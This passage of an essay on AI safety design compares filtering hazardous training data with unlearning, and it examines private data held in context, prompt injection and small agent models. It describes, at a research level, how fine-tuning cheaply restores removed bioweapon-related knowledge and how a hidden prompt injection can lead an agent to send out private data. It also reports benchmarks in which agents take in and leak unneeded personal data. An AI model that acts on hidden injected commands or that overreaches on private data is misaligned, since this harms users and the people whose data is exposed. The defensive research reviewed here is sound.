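Of the four candidates, hazardous knowledge is the most literal counterpart to a stored chemical. People can list what a model shouldn't know and then question the model to check. Most tasks don't need hazardous knowledge; the invoice firm, for example, has no use for a model that can explain how a virus becomes airborne. A developer can also leave out one subject and keep the rest, at least roughly.

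### Screening the training text

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the main training run, from a huge collection of text that comes largely from the web. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce models that knew little of the biology relevant to weapons. They worked in five steps:

1. They used a language model to extract warning terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subject.
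2. They searched every training document for these terms. More than 91% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight through.
3. They either discarded all the remaining documents or passed them to a small classifier, a program that had learned from about 198,000 labelled examples to judge what a document was about. The classifier discarded only the ones that looked dangerous.
4. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what was left, and another on the unfiltered text for comparison. Each model saw 550 billion tokens.
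5. They tested all the models on the dangerous subject and on general ability.

The word list alone removed 8.42% of the documents from the main run. In a shorter final stage, which used more instructive text, it removed 9.36%. Adding the classifier cut this to 4.96%, because it classified nearly half of the documents the word list caught in that stage as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as the training.

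O'Brien and colleagues tested for dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test is easy to game. Random guessing gets 25%, but always picking the longest answer gets 46%, and they had trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50%. They therefore dropped every question that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them.

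On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the ordinary version they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, though some other safeguards lowered scores more. The researchers found no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and subjects other than biology. But the models were weak for their size, and the tests might miss subtler damage.

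Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering cut performance on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by 33%, with no significant loss elsewhere. The 33% is the drop in the model's margin over guessing, which gets 25%. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the margin shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Even the unfiltered model did not do much better than guessing, so it had little dangerous knowledge to lose.

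Commercial developers also filter their training data, but they publish little about it. OpenAI has said it removed hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, a researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the big companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, with filters for particular harms left to future training runs.

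### Tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents is a crude way to filter training data. An article about cheese may contain a sentence about a dangerous bacterium, and models can learn from such sentences. GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI trained on English pages, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They either replaced each unwanted token with a blank or let the model read it without learning to predict it. Their models, of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping knowledge of biology.

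They measured the effect in training compute. The largest model trained with medical tokens blanked out predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model would after 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents instead gave a fraction of about 1/30. The factor of 7,000 makes the loss look larger than it was, because late in training a model needs a lot of extra compute for a small improvement in prediction. But the filtered models also scored near chance on medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects held up.

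Contrary to a common objection, a model probably doesn't need to understand a dangerous question in order to refuse it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose training data had tokens blanked out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. To refuse, it probably only had to detect that a question was unfamiliar.

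### Does filtering work better in larger models?

In three sets of experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. Rathi and Radford found this in medicine. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found it in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found it in models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text.

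Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data. They then tested how well filtered and unfiltered models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, predicted the effects of mutations on proteins. They scored the predictions by their agreement with laboratory measurements, with 1 being perfect. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, both kinds of model improved by about 0.23.

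So the filtered models still got better at the forbidden subject as they grew, about a third as fast as the unfiltered ones, presumably because viral proteins have something in common with other proteins. The widening gap shows that filtering prevents more in a larger model, but a designer who wants to cap harm needs to know how much ability remains, and in this experiment that increased with size.

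None of these experiments used a model with more than 7 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models are probably at least a hundred times bigger. Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend might eventually reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter.

### Leaving knowledge out or covering it up

The cheaper approach is to train on everything and deal with the dangerous knowledge afterwards. One unlearning method, RMU, trains the model further so that hazardous text produces near-random activity inside it, while harmless text produces its usual activity. A related method, circuit breaking, diverts the activity that hazardous text would normally cause. Neither method requires a new pretraining run, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model.

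These methods resemble the fire insulation in Kletz's example because fine-tuning can undo them, much as a maintenance crew can remove insulation. *Deep Ignorance* quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model, and that more fine-tuning can bring them back.

O'Brien and colleagues compared the two approaches by attacking their own models. They fine-tuned each one on up to 305 million tokens of text about the dangerous subject, in 10,000 small updates. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best models that relied on suppression. When they fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia text instead, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models learned nothing dangerous because the text had no such information in it.

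The second result matters even to companies with no bad intentions, because they routinely fine-tune models for their own use. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports that RMU cut one model's score on hazardous biology questions to 37.4%, but the score rose to 82.0% after 250 million tokens of standard further training. A copy that had never gone through unlearning scored 84.5%.

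Leaving the knowledge out is therefore closer to inherent safety than suppressing it, which is more like an added control. But the advantage varies with the method. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo token blanking as to undo RMU, but only 1.5 times as much to undo document filtering. Some of the advantage may not come from missing information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that rewriting a model's weights in an equivalent form, which leaves its answers unchanged, can change which model relearns fastest.

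Filtering also has to start early. *DETER* (2026) summarizes Rathi and Radford's finding that suppression is weaker when filtering begins partway through pretraining. A developer with a finished model would have to retrain it.

### The price of putting it back

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 305 million tokens is not much. It is about 1/1,800 of the text their models were trained on. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single modern chip, which would cost about $50 to rent for that long.

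The attacker also needs the right text, which may be harder to get. The WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. If so, the safety of a filtered open-weight model depends on how scarce the removed documents are, much as a plant can refill an emptied tank if someone will sell it the chemical.

For viruses, anyone can get the removed data, because most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the sequences they had removed, the models regained nearly all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or less than $80 of computing. That is about 0.4% of the compute used in the original training, by the approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens.

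Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model took 30 to 80 times as much compute as restoring one a twentieth as large. If that trend continued, the compute required might become an obstacle for much bigger models. The researchers conclude that, at present sizes, filtering isn't enough by itself, and that someone may have to control access to the models or to the dangerous data.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers faces less risk, because outsiders can't fine-tune the model unless the company allows it or loses control of the weights.

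### Knowledge that arrives another way

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tried worked against fine-tuning and supplied text combined.

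The model may add little for a person who can find the right paper and understand it, since he could simply read it. But a novice may want the model because it can explain a paper he can't follow.

A capable model might also infer information that was left out of its training data. In one test, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, which the filter had always allowed. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed well ahead.

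Other evidence suggests that specific knowledge is hard to rebuild. When the same researchers removed only some families of virus, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others, so knowing one family was a poor substitute for knowing another. Li's finding that longer reasoning didn't help with the most obscure facts fits this.

The disagreement is about what makes a dangerous procedure difficult. If the difficult part is knowing a laboratory result, such as which mutation has a certain effect, a model that hasn't read the result can't easily deduce it. If the difficult part is planning, or spotting why an experiment failed, general science and good reasoning may be enough. None of these experiments used a model that reasons at length before it answers, so they don't settle the question. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help with such a model, because if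 it had to reason its way to a dangerous answer, it would write out more of its thinking for a monitoring system to catch. But this benefit depends on an added control, and it exists only where someone is monitoring the model.

### What should stay in?

Developers need to decide where a dangerous subject ends. Some of the information that helps people make vaccines also helps them make weapons. According to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), dangerous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect, so neither a list of words nor a broad cut separates them. The paper proposes labeling the hazardous sentences in the training text, letting the model learn them anyway, and then training it on how to respond. This keeps the full inventory of hazardous knowledge in the model and relies on the labels for safety.

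When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, they lost mainly ordinary chemistry and biology. The classifier that did best on documents they had generated for testing made the results slightly worse when they added it as a second check on real training text. Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels and found that even a few more mistakes weakened the filter considerably. They could compensate by removing much more text, but that made the models worse at everything.

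One way around the problem is to make the knowledge detachable. Roland and colleagues added small modules to a model and trained it so that each module stored most of what the model learned about one subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. The developer can then switch off the virology module for the public and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. In an 800-million-parameter model, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering the training data, even after a small fine-tuning attack. The modules needed only one training run, whereas filtering would have needed a separate run for each combination of subjects.

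*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another benefit of this kind of training. If some dangerous documents have the wrong label, the model still tends to store part of what it learns from them in the detachable module. A developer who keeps the module still holds the hazard, as a chemical company does when it moves a tank to another site. To remove the hazard, the developer has to delete the module before releasing the model.

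### Hazards that aren't facts

Some of the worst things an AI system might do don't require dangerous knowledge. A model can deceive its users, or an agent can delete files without permission, using only ordinary abilities. Removing documents about computer files from the agent's training data wouldn't prevent the deletions unless it also made the agent useless.

Filtering may still have some effect on behaviour. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or cheat in training, so that models are less able and less inclined to do so. They didn't test this idea, leaving it for later work.

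Experiments with offensive text give reason for doubt. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which researchers filtered toxic writing from the training data and then trained the models to behave safely. Some of the resulting models were easier to trick than unfiltered ones. They think the likely explanation is that scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a tendency to be rude or comply with harmful requests doesn't require any particular fact.

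In chemical terms, filtering deals with a substance that someone can name, but it does much less about a hazard that comes from how the whole plant runs.

### Passing a test and doing the work

Almost all the results so far measure whether a model can answer questions or predict text. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help people carry out practical tasks. Between June and August 2025 they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a working laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks resembled building a harmless virus from its genetic sequence.

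The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. One could use the internet without AI, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Participants received no instructions and had to work out which materials they needed.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they generally got further through the steps of each task. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle a dish of cells teaches more than reading a good description.

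The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were so few successes in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could also have made success less likely. The models are now more than a year old, and a trained biologist might have got more out of them.

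This makes it hard to say what a filter achieves. Suppose it cuts a model's score on WMDP-Bio from 50% to 25%. That may change very little for a novice whose cell cultures keep dying, but it could matter a great deal to someone who has the practical skills and lacks one piece of information. Halving the contents of a tank halves the most it can leak, but nobody has a similar rule for test scores.

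### Scoring knowledge

| Candidate | Caps the worst harm from one use? | Measurable before an accident? | Can the task be done with less? | Does the removal last? | Does nothing remain elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model knows | Partly, where the harm needs specific facts that the user can't supply | Partly | Usually | Partly; longer if the weights stay private | No |

Knowledge does better than model size on the first test, because the developer can target dangerous facts and leave those about bridges and museums alone. It does worse on the second, because a developer can count the documents a filter removed but not the ones it missed, and evaluating the model covers only the questions someone thought to ask.

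Most tasks need no hazardous knowledge, so the invoice firm passes the third test easily. The toxicologists can't pass it because their work requires that knowledge. On the fourth test, filtering lasts longer than unlearning, but an attacker who has the data can reverse the filtering for less than $100 in computing costs, at least in models of the sizes researchers have tested.

Filtering fails the last test because the documents remain on websites and in journals, and their contents remain in the weights of models whose developers didn't filter them out.

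## Is the inventory the context length?

Filtering the training data doesn't control what a model reads later. That text can supply the dangerous facts that a filter left out, and can include things that no training filter deals with, such as a customer's bank details or the password to a company's server. The operator can choose how much of this text to supply for each query.

### Vessel, process and store

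A chemical engineer would split context length into three quantities and measure each one separately.

The capacity of a model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, and it corresponds to the size of a vessel. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested models with capacities from 130,000 tokens (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 1.05 million (Gemini 3 Flash). At four characters a token, that is roughly one to eight novels.

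The contents are whatever is in the context window at a given moment, like the material in process. They include the operator's instructions, the user's question, any documents and the results of earlier steps. The contents usually grow as an agent works, because the result of each tool call is added to them.

Storage is what the system keeps outside the context window, such as notes and saved facts about the user. *PersistBench* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the assistants that remember things between conversations. It tests the common practice of copying these memories into the assistant's instructions. This copying puts the stored material back into process whether or not the task needs it.

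The contents of a context window matter more than its capacity, because no data can leak from an empty window, however large it is. Capacity does limit how much an operator can load at once, but a 130,000-token window can hold 260 customer records of 500 tokens each, so a limit that high protects hardly anyone.

### What a fuller window puts at risk

The most direct danger is disclosure. Once private data or a password is in the context window, the model may repeat it in an email, a form or a later answer, and an attacker may be able to get the model to reveal it.

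Text from strangers is dangerous for a different reason. A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it may obey a command that someone has hidden in a web page or an email, which security researchers call prompt injection. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains such a command. An agent that reads 5 pages has a 0.5% chance of encountering one, and an agent that reads 500 has a chance of about 39%. The danger is greatest when the context window also holds private data and the agent can send messages, because an attacker can then use the hidden command to have the data sent to them.

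Early work in 2024 also found that very long inputs can weaken a model's safety training. Later models still have trouble with ordinary instructions. Zeng and colleagues found that agents often forgot earlier instructions as their contexts grew, and *SagaScale* (2026), a test using full-length novels, found that some models stopped following simple formatting rules. Formatting an answer incorrectly is much less serious than failing to refuse a dangerous request, so this is only indirect evidence that long inputs weaken safety training in newer models.

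### Answering one customer's query

DuPont made MIC and used it immediately. The nearest equivalent in AI is retrieval, in which the system fetches only the text that the current step needs. The usual form is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software cuts documents into passages, finds the ones most similar to the question and puts them in the context window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a "just in time" version in which the agent keeps only file names, links or saved searches and loads the contents when it needs them.

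Suppose a small firm has 600 customers and keeps about 500 tokens on each one. A customer asks why the firm charged her twice in March. The firm could load all 600 records, about 300,000 tokens, which would fit in the 400,000-token window of GPT-5.4 mini. The window would then contain the private details of 599 people who have nothing to do with the question. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $0.75 per million input tokens for that model, so each query would cost about 22 cents.

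Alternatively, the assistant could separately fetch the customer's account number, her March payments and the firm's refund rule. The only personal data in the context window would then be part of one customer's record. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same choice. A request for two blood-test values returns only those values, while a request for the whole record also returns the patient's national identity number and home address.

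A system that holds less has to fetch more, and each fetch can fail. If each one succeeds 98% of the time, all three succeed about 94% of the time, and a task that needs ten fetches succeeds about 82% of the time. The plant at Institute faced a similar problem, because a smaller stock of MIC would have meant more starts and stops.

Most failed fetches would leave the customer without an answer, which is annoying but doesn't expose anyone. If the assistant fetched the wrong account, it might reveal one stranger's payments. Harm is roughly proportional to the number of people exposed, so leaks would have to become 600 times as frequent to cancel the gain from holding one record instead of 600. Three fetches are very unlikely to increase leaks that much.

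All this assumes that the assistant can't fetch the other 599 records. If its search tool accepts any account number, an attacker who gains control of the assistant can request every record. EPA's rules count connected vessels as one process, and in the same way, if an assistant has free access to a database, the whole database should count as its inventory. The firm can break the connection by having ordinary software take the account number from the customer's login, so that the model can't change it.

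An operator can also remove material during a task. Anthropic suggests clearing old tool results or replacing a long history with a summary. The operator can also give a messy search to a separate agent, which may read tens of thousands of tokens but returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. These techniques are meant to keep the model accurate, and they protect secrets only if the summary leaves them out.

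### Do agents take only what they need?

Under the privacy-law principle of data minimisation, an organisation should collect and use only the personal data it needs for a given purpose. Researchers have tested whether AI agents follow this principle.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, a shop and a code-sharing site. Each task came with a chat, email or note that mixed useful and irrelevant private information. In one, the agent had to comment on a colleague's code, and its comment mentioned another colleague's upcoming absence. Agents built on GPT-4 and Llama models leaked irrelevant private details in 12% to 46% of tasks. A prompt that explained the principle of using private information only when necessary, with worked examples, cut this to between 6% and 18%, though the agents completed slightly fewer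 tasks.

The same researchers report that models seem more careful when asked directly whether sharing a detail is appropriate than when acting as agents. However, their comparison appears to use the agents' task-completion scores instead of their privacy scores. With the privacy scores from their main results, GPT-4o still looks worse as an agent, protecting privacy in 64% of tasks compared with 92% of its answers, but Llama 3.3 did slightly better as an agent, at 88% compared with 82%. These are 2024 models, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

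AgentDAM gave the agent private data and measured what it revealed. PrivacyPeek measures what an agent takes in. Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,182 cases with invented records, no attacker, and at least one way to finish each task without unnecessary data. All ten agents took in more data than they needed in some cases, from 6.8% of cases for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. The rate was 21% for GPT-5.1 and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

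Agents that completed more tasks generally took more unnecessary data. Weak agents giving up early doesn't fully explain this, because among completed tasks alone, the small Llama model overreached in only 7.6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 54%. But Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, found that small models need more personal information to do a job well. They took real user messages and searched for the most private version that still produced an equally good answer. For GPT-5 they could delete 85.7% of the sensitive details. For a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters they could delete only 19.3%, and had to leave 69.7% unchanged.

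A firm that switches to a smaller model may therefore have to put more private data in the context window. The result depends partly on using another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether answers to open-ended messages were as good as before.

Telling agents to take less helps only somewhat. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an instruction lowered GPT-5.1's rate from 21% to 12% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48% to 36%. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) gave five open-weight models a choice of sources for the same fact. To find an airport terminal, for example, an agent could ask the user, check a public flight page or open the user's travel account, which also held passport details. The models opened the confidential source in 30% of valid runs, and in 45% when the user wasn't available to answer. A privacy instruction lowered the 30% by about 1 percentage point, labels showing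 how intrusive each source was lowered it by 7, and both together by 15.

In the terms used earlier, instructions and labels are "don't" controls, while a tool that can return only two blood-test values is a "can't" control, a kind that Zhang and colleagues recommend.

Stored memories cause similar trouble. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that in PersistBench, the median model wrongly carried memories from one part of a user's life into another in 53% of the cases designed to test this. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a related test, in which an assistant that knows a user's medical history has to help with a loan application. The paper reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it disclose irrelevant personal details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Operators can limit this by saving less, deleting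 outdated memories and loading only those relevant to the task.

Nobody has measured the total exposure of an agent that uses databases, memory and tools together. According to the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), every benchmark it covers tests only one of the places where data can leak.

### Does a longer input make the answer worse?

Holding more text can make a model's answers worse, an effect usually called context rot. Flixborough's product did not get worse in this way when the plant held more cyclohexane. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reported the effect in 18 models, though Chroma sells retrieval software and has an interest in the result.

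Zeng and colleagues gave agents 15 office-style tasks, such as making a timetable of a student's exams from course pages and emails. They kept the instructions the same and increased the data the agents had to handle from 8,000 tokens to 256,000. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96% to 14.7%, and GPT-5.2's from 72% to 21.3%. The agents also explored less and sometimes altered facts. Part of the drop is probably because the tasks required more work, since a student with more courses has more exams to find.

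*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. On the longer inputs, nearly all of them were less accurate, and most made up more answers about things that weren't in the documents. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate of made-up answers rose from 42% to 54%.

Researchers disagree about whether length itself makes models perform worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) concluded that it does, because models did worse on long inputs even when the distracting text was hidden from them. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, challenges this with a test in which a model has to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text. Random numbers or words around the sentence did almost no harm, even at 32,000 tokens in the one model that Liu tested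 at that length. Sentences in the same format cut accuracy to between 11% and 21%, and nearly all the damage came from those that gave the river a different code.

Liu also hid the harmless filler from the model while still counting its positions, as the 2025 experiment had done. Accuracy fell by 46 percentage points, although the same filler did no harm when it was visible. Hiding text seems to create gaps in the position numbering that did not occur in training, so it is a poor way to measure the effect of length. Liu's study has one author and mostly uses models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and it found that blank padding did make answers to exam questions worse. It makes a good case that contents matter more than length for looking things up, but not necessarily for reasoning.

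For the firm with 600 customers, this is another reason to fetch only one record. The other 599 records have the same format and list similar charges in the same month, so they are much more distracting than random words.

### When the danger is missing information

The best argument for a full window is that a model can't use a passage it never receives. Hamilton and colleagues tested this with safety questions about three factory machines. As an example of how hard these questions can be, they describe a worker asking what happens if a robot takes 1,000 milliseconds to stop when its safety limit is 200. The answer depends on several parts of the manual, and a wrong answer could lead to a worker's injury.

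Loading all three manuals for every question gave 73.1% correct answers, and the better of two retrieval methods gave 65.4%. Loading the manuals therefore gave about one more correct answer in every 13 questions, at 26 times the cost per question.

Retrieval does worst when an answer needs several passages. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) found that a search turns up at least one relevant passage much more reliably than it turns up all of them. Retrieval may also separate a passage from the title or author that would identify it. Their comparison of retrieval with a full context window on news articles favours the full window, because they made sure it contained the right articles, while retrieval had to search all 609. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) tested an improved retrieval system and found that failures from missing evidence were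 still most common on questions that needed four linked passages.

Letting the model search again recovers much of the loss. In *SagaScale*, when a novel fitted in the window, loading all of it beat simple retrieval by 10.9% on average, but beat an agent that could search repeatedly by only 4.4%. According to *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026), a model limited to a single search "has no recourse" if it receives the wrong passages. That paper proposes starting with passages and opening the full document only when the extra evidence seems worth the delay and cost.

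The machine manuals contain nothing secret, so loading all of them exposes nobody. An operator who wants to reduce the inventory should first remove private records, passwords and text from strangers. Cutting a safety manual to shorten the context would lose correct answers without removing any of these hazards.

### Scoring context

The scorecard has one row for context length, but its three parts score so differently that they need a row each.

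| Candidate | Caps the worst harm from one use? | Measurable before an accident? | Can the task be done with less? | Does the removal last? | Does nothing remain elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window capacity | Only at a very high level | Yes | Often | Partly | No |
| Window contents | Yes, for disclosure, if the system can't fetch more | Yes | Usually, but with more missed information | Only if the tools enforce it | No |
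| Storage between sessions | Partly | Yes | Often | Partly | Rarely |

The contents of the context are the closest match so far to a chemical inventory. An assistant that holds one customer's payments and has no access to anyone else's can't reveal the other 599 customers' data, even if an attacker fully controls it. This limit is as firm as the size of a tank, but it applies only to disclosure. One malicious sentence in a short email can still make an agent delete files, and a short text can supply a dangerous procedure that the developer kept out of the training data.

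An operator can count the records in the context window before anything goes wrong, which is easier than finding out what a model knows. Keeping that count low is harder, because an agent may fetch more than it needs and an administrator can widen its access in seconds. The reduction lasts only while someone keeps the agent's tools narrow.

Retrieval fails the last test because it transfers the risk. The firm's 600 records stay in its database, and a thief who breaks into it still gets all of them. The database is a better place for the records than the model's context, though, since it can check who is requesting them and doesn't follow instructions in a stranger's email.

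## How is a smaller sufficient model made, and what does it keep of the larger one?

An assistant that fetches one customer's record at a time reads little more than it needs, but its model may still be far larger than the job requires. To replace that model, a firm has to find out how small a model can be and still do the job. If no existing small model is good enough, the firm can train one, usually by distillation from its current large model. The new model may then acquire traits that nobody chose, either from the large model or from the weights it started with.

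### Finding the smallest model that will do

A designer can look for a sufficient model in four steps:

1. Write down the task, including every kind of input the system will receive and every output it may give.
2. Set a tolerable error rate, based on what an error costs. A misdirected invoice wastes a few minutes, so the invoice firm can accept one in 100.
3. Test models on real examples, from the smallest up, and stop at the first one that meets the standard.
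4. Add a margin for cases unlike the ones in the test.

Testing should start with the smallest model, because a designer who starts with the largest will find that it passes and have little reason to try smaller ones.

The test needs enough cases to give a reliable estimate of the error rate. If a model gets 300 invoices out of 300 right, the firm can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 1%. Trying many models on the same 300 invoices weakens that assurance. If the firm passes any model that makes three mistakes or fewer, a model whose true error rate is 1.5% has about a one in three chance of passing. If the firm tries four such models, at least one will probably pass by luck. The firm should check the winner on invoices that it hasn't used before.

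The margin matters because next year's invoices will differ from last year's. Suppose the model sorts 99.5% of familiar invoices correctly but only 80% of those from new suppliers or in a new layout. If one invoice in 20 is unfamiliar, overall accuracy is about 98.5%, and a model that seemed to beat the standard fails it. The firm could pick a slightly larger model or have a clerk handle any invoice from a supplier that isn't on its list. The clerk is often the better choice, because a larger model also brings abilities unrelated to invoices, and spare ability, like the MIC reserve at Institute, is a buffer with a hazard of its own.

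### Small errors over many steps

The chance of failure grows with the number of steps in an agent's task, as it did with the number of fetches for the customer's query. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, then

chance that the whole task succeeds = p^n

where n is the number of steps. At 99% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 36% of the time. To finish 99% of 20-step tasks, the model has to get about 99.95% of its steps right, which allows one mistake in 2,000. Confirming that by testing would take about 6,000 steps without an error.

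These figures can be too pessimistic. Errors may cluster in a few difficult tasks. If they all fell in 1% of tasks, the agent would still finish the other 99%. Ordinary software can also catch some mistakes, such as an account number with a digit missing. If it caught nine errors in ten and the model then corrected them, accuracy per step would rise from 99% to 99.9%, and the 20-step task would succeed about 98% of the time.

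A designer therefore can't choose a model for an agent by looking at only one step. A model that is more than sufficient for sorting invoices may be useless for a job with 20 decisions in a row, even if each decision is as easy as sorting an invoice.

### The case for small models in agents

The best-known argument for small models in agents is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at Nvidia, which makes AI chips. They define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough to serve one user. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They argue mainly from cost and suitability, not safety.

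They argue that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a large model can do. Its designers write long instructions to keep a generalist to a few tasks, such as filling in a form for another program. A small model trained on those tasks would be enough, and it might do better, because the program reading the form needs exactly the same format every time. The researchers estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. A developer can also fine-tune the smaller model in a few hours of chip time.

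"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI", a paper from Nvidia, cites several models as evidence that small models are capable enough. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models at commonsense reasoning and writing code. Salesforce's xLAM-2, with 8 billion, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools. Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. It says that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperforms Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. DeepSeek's own results show the small model far ahead in mathematics, but it scored 49% on graduate-level science questions, compared with Claude's 65%. Two of the model families the paper lists are Nvidia's own.

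They also estimated what share of the calls to a large model a specialised small one could handle in three open-source agents. The estimates were 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates programs by looking at the screen. These are judgements, since the researchers didn't replace any models or measure any errors.

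Even when a small model could take over a large share of a task's calls, the switch may not be worthwhile. Suppose a task takes 20 calls and fails if any of them is wrong. If a large model gets 99.9% of the calls right, the task fails about 2% of the time. If a small model that is right 99% of the time takes over 12 of the calls, the task fails about 12% of the time.

The researchers answer several objections, including the claim that a large model will always outperform a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task, because it understands language better. They reply that a developer can fine-tune the small model for that task and give it more computation per question. This seems right for a designer who wants sufficiency, since the small model only has to meet the standard, not beat the large one. They also reply that agents break complex problems into simple pieces. That helps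 with each piece, but it adds steps, so each step must be more reliable.

Another objection is that a company serving thousands of customers can keep one large model busy all day, while a small specialised model may sit idle. The researchers accept that this view is reasonable and that the answer depends on the case.

They suggest converting an agent gradually. The company would log the agent's calls to the large model, remove sensitive data, group the calls into recurring tasks, choose a small model for each, and fine-tune it on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. It would repeat the process as usage changes. The advice is practical but includes no error rate at which to stop. The four steps above would supply one. The logging also creates a store of everything the agent has read, which the company has to protect or delete.

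The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) makes small models the default and keeps large ones for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgements. Such a system, like the phone app that forwards difficult questions, still has the large model's abilities and uses them where a mistake would matter most. The Nvidia researchers don't propose getting rid of large models either.

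### How distillation works

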